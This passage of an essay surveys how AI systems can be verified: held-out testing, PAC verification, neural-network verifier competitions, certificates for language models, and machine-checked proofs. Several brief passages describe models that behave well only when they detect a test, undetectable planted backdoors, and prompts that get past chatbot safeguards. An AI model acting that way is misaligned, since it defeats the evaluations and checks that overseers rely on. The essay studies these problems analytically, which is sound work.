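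Fixing each failure and extrapolating the improvement still takes impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program, whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first bug fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

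Redundancy looks more promising, but it depends on the components failing independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two such components, each failing once in n cases, would fail together only once in n² cases. Two independent detectors that each miss one dangerous input in 32,000 would jointly miss about one in a billion, and about 95,000 tests of each without a miss would be enough to support that figure. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates, and that experiments with separately written programs give reason to doubt it. Independence seems no more likely for two networks that learned from similar data.

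### What the tester has to assume

Langford says the only unverifiable assumption in his framework is that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, which is a big assumption for a deployed AI system.

A bound from testing requires the inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. One might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles, though by the rule of three, 95 percent confidence in that figure takes three million miles without a failure, and one million gives only 63 percent. If other drivers then get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold.

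If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in the test. But an attacker can make k enormous. Someone who finds one prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can send it repeatedly, however rare it was among the test prompts. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an extreme case, a learner that would pass almost any test on fresh random data but fails on every training input whose noise someone has reversed. Protection against a person who chooses the inputs calls for a proof that covers all of them.

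Reusing the test data can also break the guarantee. Reuse is fairly harmless if a developer lists 1,000 models in advance, tests them all on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. The list acts as a small H, and the margin at 99 percent confidence grows from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Reuse is much worse if the developer uses the scores to decide what to build next.

Suppose the task is to predict yes-or-no labels that are coin tosses, so no model can be right more than half the time on new data. A developer makes 1,000 models that guess at random and scores them on the same 10,000 test examples. Nearly all of them score within a percentage point of 50. The developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below half, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined model gets about 60 percent of the test examples right but is still no better than chance on new ones.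 The wider margin for 1,000 models doesn't cover the combined model, because it was not one of them and the developer built it only after seeing their scores.

Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, describe how the number of examples needed for accurate answers depends on how an analyst chooses questions about the data. If the analyst fixes k questions in advance, the number grows like log k. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the best methods need about √k examples, and essentially no method can do better. For a million questions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. A public benchmark that companies have tuned their models against for a year is therefore a poor substitute for a fresh test.

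Finally, the model might recognize the test. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about a system that behaves well only when it detects some feature unique to the test environment. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators reported that some language models can tell at least some tests from ordinary use, and that this can affect how they behave. If a model behaves well only when tested, more tests would keep lowering the calculated limit of 3/n without changing the failure rate in use. Evaluators could instead grade a random sample of the model's answers to real users, which removes the difference between test and use. But any failures in the sample would already have happened, which may be acceptable if the failure is a wrong citation but not if it is a catastrophe.

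### Is checking a model cheaper than learning one?

A held-out test can confirm that a model is right 80 percent of the time, but it doesn't show whether 80 percent is good. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with that accuracy. The buyer wants to know whether a much better model of the same kind was available.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem called PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory. The buyer has some labeled examples and exchanges messages with the seller, whom the buyer doesn't trust. At the end, the buyer either rejects the deal or accepts a model h that should satisfy:

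> true error of h ≤ lowest true error of any model in H + ε

An honest seller must be able to get a good model accepted with high probability, and a dishonest seller must have almost no chance of getting a bad one accepted, even with unlimited computing power.

The buyer could instead demand cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training program as promised. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because the seller may have used skewed data, and even a correctly executed training run on good data can get stuck and return a poor model. They want the buyer to reject a poor model even if the seller ran the program as promised.

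If the buyer knows that H contains a model with no errors, or almost none, a held-out test with on the order of 1/ε² examples is enough to check a model. Learning a good model takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of complexity from classical learning theory. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can require arbitrarily many times more examples than checking.

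When nobody knows how well the best model in H does, the buyer can't tell whether an error of 15 percent is good or bad, and can't test every alternative to find out. The seller can sometimes help by supplying evidence against the alternatives. Suppose that H contains only rules of the form "a papaya is tasty if its softness is at least t", and that the seller's rule is wrong 12 percent of the time. The seller claims that 10 percent of all papayas are tasty despite a softness below 4, and another 10 percent taste bad despite a softness above 6. If t is 4 or more, the rule gets all the firm, tasty papayas wrong. If t is below 4, it gets all the soft, bad ones wrong. Every rule in H is therefore wrong at least 10 percent of the time, so the seller's is within 2 percentage points of the best. The buyer only has to confirm the two 10 percent figures on a new sample of papayas.

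Goldwasser and colleagues extended this trick to rules made of d thresholds side by side. The number of examples needed grows roughly as d for learning such a rule and as √d for checking one. With a million thresholds, checking takes about a thousand times fewer examples than learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their buyer had to accept an error of up to twice the best possible, plus ε. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two. They also proved that if the buyer can assume nothing about the data, checking takes at least on the order of √d examples for every class H. For one class that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, a buyer who insists on a model from that class needs about as many examples to check as to learn.

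That class shows that verification can be as hard as learning for this specification. Measuring the error of h is still easy. The hard part is establishing that no other model in H would have done much better. That is a claim about every model in the class, so the difficulty again depends on the complexity of the class. A buyer who needs to know only that the error is below 5 percent doesn't have to establish this.

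Timing can also reduce the number of examples needed for checking. A learner that asks k questions of its data, each depending on earlier answers, needs about √k examples. Mutreja and Shafer observe that someone who checks the answers afterward needs only about log k, because by then all the questions are fixed. Ngo and Kim use this to build a certificate that the learner publishes with the model, which is essentially a list of the answers the learner received. Any user can check the list against a small sample of their own data. If it passes, the result is very likely valid for that user's data, even if the learner trained on a different distribution. The user needs less data than the learner but roughly as much computing time, because they have to retrace the whole learning algorithm with the published answers.

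## What can be proved about a fixed network?

Programs called verifiers can automatically prove properties of a network that hold even when an attacker chooses the inputs. They now work on some networks with as many as 138 million weights, although the properties they prove are usually modest.

### From intervals to branch and bound

The toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) was easy to check by hand, case by case. A verifier can start with a cruder method, *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it. The specification is still that f(x) stays between 0 and 1 for every x from −5 to 5.

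- Since x is between −5 and 5, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 5.
- Since x − 1 is between −6 and 4, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 4.
- The difference is at least 0 − 4 and at most 5 − 0, so f(x) is between −4 and 5.

This is true but doesn't show whether the specification holds. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently, but no x makes the first 0 and the second 4. The method is *sound*, meaning it never certifies anything false, but it can fail to certify something true. It is a form of abstract interpretation, which *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes as a theory of sound approximation for checking programs without running them.

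Bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed ranges gives tighter bounds on f(x). For x between −5 and 5, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 5)/2, and ReLU(x − 1) is at least (x − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the x and gives f(x) ≤ 3. Similarly, ReLU(x) is at least 0.4x and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 0.4(x + 5), so f(x) ≥ −2. The output is therefore between −2 and 3, compared with the earlier bounds of −4 and 5.

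Carrying such lines or ranges through a network layer by layer is called *bound propagation*. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for a ReLU, so verifiers can search for good slopes with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

The verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the input range at 0 and 1. On each piece, every ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input through, so the linear expressions are exact. The three pieces are the cases in the proof by hand, and together they give an output range of exactly 0 to 1. The verifier still needs the linear expressions after splitting, because plain intervals on the third piece, where x is above 1, would give a range from 1 − 4 to 5 − 0, or −3 to 5.

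Good bounds also reduce the number of splits. With lines as bounds, one split at 0 is enough, so the verifier doesn't also need to split at 1. Below 0, both ReLUs give zero. From 0 to 5, the first ReLU is x, and the second is at least x − 1 and at most 0.8x, so f(x) lies between 0.2x and 1.

*Branch and bound* computes bounds for a region of inputs, discards the region if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on each part. The verifier also looks for counterexamples, often by following the gradient toward a violation. A network with 50 ReLUs may have 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, but one good bound can prove the property for half of them at once. With exact arithmetic and enough time, the procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample for any ReLU network and any specification made of linear inequalities. This is because only linear expressions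 remain once the splits have fixed which case each ReLU is in.

### Aircraft, photographs and traffic signs

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It split on a ReLU only when it had to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. The specification in Albarghouthi's textbook about a slow, distant aircraft is one of the ten they wrote for these networks.

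Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and specification. Three tools settled all 186, often in a few seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. The tools have improved, and most now also run on graphics processors.

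Most of the competition's image problems concern *local robustness*. The specification requires the network to label a given photograph correctly however its pixel values change, as long as none changes by more than ε. A small color photograph from CIFAR10 has 3,072 such values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, a proof covers more than 10^1,465 photographs.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the 24 problem sets show how much the difficulty varies.

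| What the networks do | Weights per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filter sentences for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognize traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sort photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sort photographs into 1,000 classes (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
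| Sort photographs with small transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The 94 percent depends on which problems were chosen, so it does not estimate how often verification works in general. Participants voted on which problem sets to include, and the people who proposed each set chose its specifications and time limits. Some made their sets harder by removing problems that a simple method could solve, but the VGG-16 set includes specifications that let only one pixel change. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can therefore be harder to verify than a network with about two thousand times as many weights.

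The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, give some idea of what the splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, first in a basic form and then with optimized slopes. If neither form gives a proof, it stops without splitting the problem. It settled 1,551 problems, a little under half of the total.

The three traffic-sign networks show that a network can have high average accuracy without being robust. They classified between 82 and 96 percent of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any of their 45 robustness specifications, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

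Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this usually makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained this way on CIFAR10 classified 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network was right and would stay right under any change of up to 2/255 of the full pixel range. A similar network classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5 percent when changes of up to 8/255 were allowed.

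Proofs about individual images can be combined with statistics to estimate how often a network is provably robust. Each proof covers every input near one image, and the share of test images with such a proof is used to estimate the share among fresh images. If nobody used the test images to choose the first network, the held-out bound gives 99 percent confidence that it is provably robust on at least 64.5 percent of fresh images from the same source.

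### What has been certified about language models

Verifying a language model the way tools verify an image classifier would mean proving a property of its output for every prompt in a large set. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, too many to test one by one. Published certificates cover either a small part of a model or the whole model on one prompt at a time.

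*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) certifies individual attention heads. An attention head is the part of a transformer that assigns a weight to each token and then takes a weighted average of what it reads from them. Each certificate proves a limit on how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction when the numbers representing the tokens vary within a small region. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the method's bounds were tighter than those of standard bound propagation, typically by a factor of four to twenty. This is progress on a difficult component, but it proves nothing about the text that GPT-2 writes.

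The sentence filters in the competition are closer to a real use. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers, and required the network to classify every point in the box correctly. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box might also not correspond to any real sentence.

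*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompt and searches through the possible responses instead. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the exact probability of that response. Suppose the verifier has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to responses it hasn't finished exploring, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.6 and 0.75. This is branch and bound again, applied to outputs instead of inputs. At each step, the method extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order settles all the responses above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

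The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For each task they used 300 prompts, many containing instructions designed to provoke bad behavior. They called a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable response was provably at least 90 percent, and risky if it was provably lower. On a toxicity task, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 was certified risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, with 20 undecided. A small Qwen model did much better: it was certified risky on 54 and safe on 142. Checking each prompt took about two minutes.

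The method scales to such large models because it only runs them and doesn't analyze their weights. However, each certificate covers a single prompt, and responses are limited to at most 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible responses grows so quickly with length. The guarantee is also relative to an automatic judge. In the toxicity task, the judge was another neural network, and a response counted as toxic if that network scored it at least 0.5.

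*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a similar tree of responses to prove that a harmful response has at least a certain probability. It steers the search with a direction in the model's internal activity associated with harmful answers. The bound holds even if the steering is wrong, because the method adds up the model's own probabilities only for harmful responses it has found. The method is useful for exposing rare failures, but it cannot prove that a prompt is safe.

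Wadhwa and colleagues went back to sampling to draw conclusions about more than one prompt. On a test for leaked email addresses, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of their adversarial prompts were risky for every model. As with any held-out test, this result holds only for prompts from the same distribution.

### Why the proofs get harder

Part of the difficulty is computational. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve every scheduling or logic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, along with many other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such verifier exists. For one of the competition's problem sets, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 logic puzzles, with up to 100 yes-or-no variables each, into ReLU networks. A puzzle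 has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes its network's output reach 1.

Four tools solved all 100. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The difficulty can depend as much on the specification as on the network. Ataei proved that certifying a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if every token's numbers can vary within a box. An efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case if the token from which the head reads the others stays fixed, or if each token can be replaced only by substitutes from a given list.

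Bounds also tend to get looser with depth. In a network whose layers each rotate a point in the plane by 45 degrees, the point's distance from the center never changes. But interval arithmetic draws an upright box around the possible points after every layer, and each box is √2 times as wide as the last. After 20 layers, the box is about 1,000 times too wide. Bounding with straight lines avoids this error, but each unsettled ReLU adds its own error, which later layers can magnify.

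For attention, Ataei traced much of the looseness to bounding one operation at a time. This method adds up the worst cases of all the operations, even though one input may not be the worst for all of them. As a result, when a verifier returns a weak certificate, the user can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. Tighter bounds help, and they may help most in deep transformers, where they are needed. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of their tighter bounds grew with the depth of the transformer.

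Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers often round. Suppose the toy network accepts any positive x. The proof by cases still works, since x − (x − 1) is 1 for every x above 1. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. At x = 16,777,218, the computer calculates 16,777,218 − 16,777,216 and outputs 2. The program violates the specification even though the proof is correct about the mathematical function.

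Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of such discrepancies. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample that worked only within a small tolerance. A counterexample now refutes a proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when run on a fixed reference system. Even that system rounds its results, so borderline cases can depend on the software version. Verifiers can account for rounding by widening every bound enough to include it, as the tool PyRAT does on ordinary processors, but the resulting bounds are less precise.

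Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organizers scored 94 answers from one leading tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect, and one from α,β-CROWN. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although its creators had an AI system write it over two months. The ACT tool reported proofs for all 200 of the small-transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. But ten of ACT's answers on other problems were wrong, and the transformer set contains few false specifications that would expose a mistake. A longer-term goal of the competition is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

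Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard bound-propagation software has to fit the weights and the coefficients of its lines into one processor's memory. They adapted techniques for spreading the training of large models over many processors. This addresses the memory limit but does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of branches.

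The competition's networks and specifications grew every year from 2020 to 2022, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). But its largest network in 2026, VGG-16, comes from a 2022 problem set. The largest language model that Wadhwa and colleagues tested has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16. Nobody has propagated bounds through such a model to prove a useful property of its behavior over a large set of prompts.

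Even a perfect verifier is useful only if the properties it checks matter. In 2021, Albarghouthi observed that most work on neural network verification concerned small changes to images. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a limit on how much each pixel can change poorly describes real disturbances, which come from rain, fog or people altering a scene. The 2026 competition went beyond image changes, with specifications for the stability of a drone, the power flows in an electricity grid and the accuracy of a database index. A new format also allows specifications that compare a network's outputs for two different inputs. One problem set used this format to specify that the outputs of the aircraft networks always move in the expected direction, and the tools refuted all 50 specifications.

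These useful properties can be written as formulas, but Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they had to settle for automatic judges. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant behavior in a network so that no efficient inspection will find it.

### Do impossibility theorems rule verification out?

Some skeptics make the stronger claim that mathematics rules out verifying AI altogether. They often cite Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from Turing's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program finishes. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something forbidden. The new program misbehaves exactly when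 P finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect the misbehavior could also always tell whether a program finishes.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as Turing's proof about a program that computes factorials. One pass through an ordinary network is also much simpler than a general program, because it takes a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs on a real computer. Trying every input would settle any specification that a computer can check, so Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle here. The obstacle is that trying them all would take far too long.

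An AI agent that runs a model in a loop, writes its own programs and uses a growing memory is closer to the general case. No verifier can correctly classify every such agent. But a verifier can return "don't know", and engineers can refuse to use any system until they have one that the verifier can prove safe.

People can also design a system so that a property is easy to prove. Suppose a network with a trillion weights controls a valve, and a final step replaces any output below 0 with 0 and any output above 1 with 1. The valve's setting is then provably between 0 and 1, whatever the weights are. The final step uses only comparisons, so rounding can't invalidate the proof. This property is very weak, since the setting could still be wrong, but it shows that some guarantees are possible even for a large, opaque network.

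A more recent theorem concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that companies put around chatbots. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get the AI to disregard them. His argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He recommends constant testing, frequent updates and preparation for quick recovery, to make new attacks more expensive than attackers can afford.

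Vassilev's theorem is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of rules for judging free-form language. It rules out a finite set of guardrails that works against every prompt for a system that must respond freely to anything in ordinary language. It doesn't rule out proofs about narrower systems, or about what a system is able to do with its outputs. For example, if a chatbot can only choose among 20 replies that people have approved, no prompt can make it produce any other. Such a chatbot would be much less useful, and the theorem suggests that this loss may be hard to avoid for a system that must respond freely.

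Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the strongest claim, that aligning AI through machine learning is logically impossible. One of the five supporting arguments is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which is closely related to being NP-hard. Even if this is right, it describes the worst case over a very flexible class of systems, and developers choose which system in that class to build. Yao's other main argument is that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behavior, so they can't supply the examples needed to teach those rules either. The inability to write down all the rules is a serious objection to anyone who promises a proof that an AI will always behave well, but it doesn't apply to a proof that an aircraft network meets ten stated requirements. Yao also accepts that limiting a system's capability could keep verification feasible.

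### Do prediction and proof fail for the same reason?

A skeptic of verification has a better argument than the impossibility theorems. The skeptic can argue that theorists couldn't predict what training would produce because nobody has a short description of what large networks compute, and that a short proof about a network would need such a description too. If so, the failure of prediction is evidence that verification will fail, because both have the same cause.

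The best evidence on this question comes from a study of very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained 151 single-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower limit on the networks' accuracy. The strategies differed in how much they used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out how a network's parts produce its behavior.

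Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can get an exact result by trying every list. This is feasible for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, of which there are about 16.8 million, but not for lists of ten, of which there are about 10¹⁸. A proof can instead use the networks' fairly simple mechanism, in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and another part of the network copies the number that received the most attention. The proof compares numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, and then bounds the error that leftover attention to smaller numbers can cause.

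Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds, as one would expect from the common-cause argument. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further, arguing that such bounds are generally vacuous without a mechanistic explanation.

The study also shows why a rough explanation may not be enough. Real weights deviate from the neat mechanism in many small ways with no apparent pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. If there are 1,000 deviations of 0.01 each and their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3. A proof that doesn't use information about the signs must allow for all of them being the same, which gives 10. Over many layers, this could make the bound too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to replace worst-case proofs here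 with arguments about what typically happens.

Generalization theory offers some independent evidence that shorter descriptions help. Its bounds for language models became informative when researchers found ways to compress the models, although this only produced shorter computer files and didn't require anyone to understand the mechanism.

But the evidence for a common cause is limited. Gross and colleagues call their finding preliminary, and it comes from one toy task on networks that lack many of the parts of larger transformers. They were also proving accuracy, which depends on almost everything the network has learned, while many specifications depend on much less. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16 without anyone supplying an explanation of how its 138 million weights recognize objects. The proof about the valve needs no information about the large network. A short proof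 needs a short reason why the property holds, and such a reason can exist even when there is no short description of the whole network.

The argument is therefore weak for local or deliberately engineered properties. It is considerably stronger for broad claims about learned behavior, such as that a chatbot will never deceive its users, because nobody has a formula for such a property or a short description of the mechanism that would ensure it.

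To predict what training will produce, a theorist needs to know in advance what kind of mechanism will emerge, but a verifier can use an explanation that someone found by taking the finished network apart. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes doing this by extracting the part of a transformer responsible for a particular task and turning the explanation of that part into claims that an automatic solver can check for a finite set of inputs. If the explanation is wrong, the check fails, whether the explanation came from a theory, a person or another AI.

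## Can outputs be checked without understanding the model that wrote them?

Someone who checks an output can ignore the network entirely. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. A user who doesn't trust the model could work out the answer again, but the job is easier if the model also supplies two numbers, −3 and 7. The user then has to confirm only this:

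- 21 divides both numbers, since 1,071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22.
- −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and also supplies the numbers −3 and 7. A simple program can confirm that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of that equation, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. The answer is therefore right, even if the model got −3 and 7 by guessing. Evidence of this kind, which a simple program can check, is a *certificate*. Computer scientists call a method that supplies one with every answer a certifying algorithm. The program that checks the certificates can be small enough for people to inspect, however large and poorly understood the model is.

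### Checking translations instead of the translator

The clearest precedent is compilers, which translate human-readable programs into instructions for a processor. Compilers are large programs with bugs of their own, which can turn a correct program into a faulty one. To prove a compiler correct, someone has to show that it translates every possible program correctly, and then update the proof whenever the compiler changes. The proof of one compiler, CompCert, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

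In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed *translation validation* as an alternative to proving a compiler correct. The compiler runs as usual. After each run, a separate program called a validator tries to prove that the compiled instructions do the same thing as the source program.

Suppose a program divides a whole number x by 2 and rounds toward zero. The compiler replaces the division with a faster instruction, which shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right. Both give 3 for x = 7, but for x = −1 the division gives 0 and the shift gives −1, because a shift always rounds down. The validator would reject this translation. If the compiler instead adds 1 to negative numbers before shifting, the results agree for every x, and the validator can prove this by treating negative and non-negative numbers separately.

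Validating a compiler's translation requires a precise definition of what the source and target languages mean, but not knowledge of how the compiler works. The validator may fail to prove that a correct translation is correct, in which case the programmer can compile again without the optimization it couldn't verify. Engineers understand compilers far better than anyone understands a large neural network, and they still found it useful to check translations one by one.

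George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, published in 1997, applies a similar idea to programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the receiving computer's safety rules, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rules.

### Rejection and retry

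A producer that is usually wrong can still be useful if a checker catches its mistakes. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts are correct and come with valid evidence. The checker accepts all of these, and also a share q of the faulty attempts. If the model makes independent attempts until the checker accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is:

> p / (p + (1 − p)q)

A sound checker never accepts a faulty answer, so q is zero and an accepted answer is correct with probability 1 for any p above zero. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will need 200 attempts on average, but its accepted answer is just as reliable as one from a model that always succeeds. If the model can't solve the problem, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. A forecast of the model's ability would help the user estimate how many attempts it will need, but doesn't affect whether an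 accepted answer is correct.

A sound checker's guarantee is the same after a billion attempts, whereas repeated attempts can gradually make a held-out test worthless.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense: the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports a 2025 experiment in which an AI coding agent typically wrote a proof, ran the proof checker Lean, read the error messages and tried to fix the errors. It often reached a valid proof after several rounds. Lean's strictness makes it laborious for people to use, but gives an agent detailed feedback for its next attempt.

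### Proofs that nobody can read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a printed proof would have been far too long for any person to check, so he released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which works on formalizing mathematics, and the organization that develops Lean certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

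A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the proof mechanically, confirming that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The proof may contain pointless detours or ideas no mathematician would have thought of, but the kernel only has to check that the steps are valid.

People have to check the statement, because the kernel can't determine whether the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. It proposes that every point where the function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2. Stating this takes only a few lines of Lean, but a reader must also check the definition of the zeta function. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already had one. Mathematicians can test such a definition by using it to prove familiar facts, such as the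 formula for the function as an infinite sum.

Software can do some of the checking. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic ran a comparator, a program that confirmed the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can prove any statement by adding it as an axiom.

A wrong definition can be just as misleading. If a file defined the zeta function as a function that is never zero, its version of the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept the proof. A reader can find such a mistake without following the proof or knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

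### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Before AI could write proofs, formal verification took too much work to be common in ordinary software. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal-methods company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

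The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Programmers had already written small test programs that pass an input to a library. A fuzzer runs such a program on as many inputs as time allows. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into specifications, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. In words, each one is roughly:

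> For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can exploit these errors. An assertion is a condition that programmers expect to hold every time a program reaches a certain point. Fuzzing could never try every input under 64 MB, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

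Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per test program. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, though the seL4 team proved a much stronger property, that the code does what a detailed description of the system requires.

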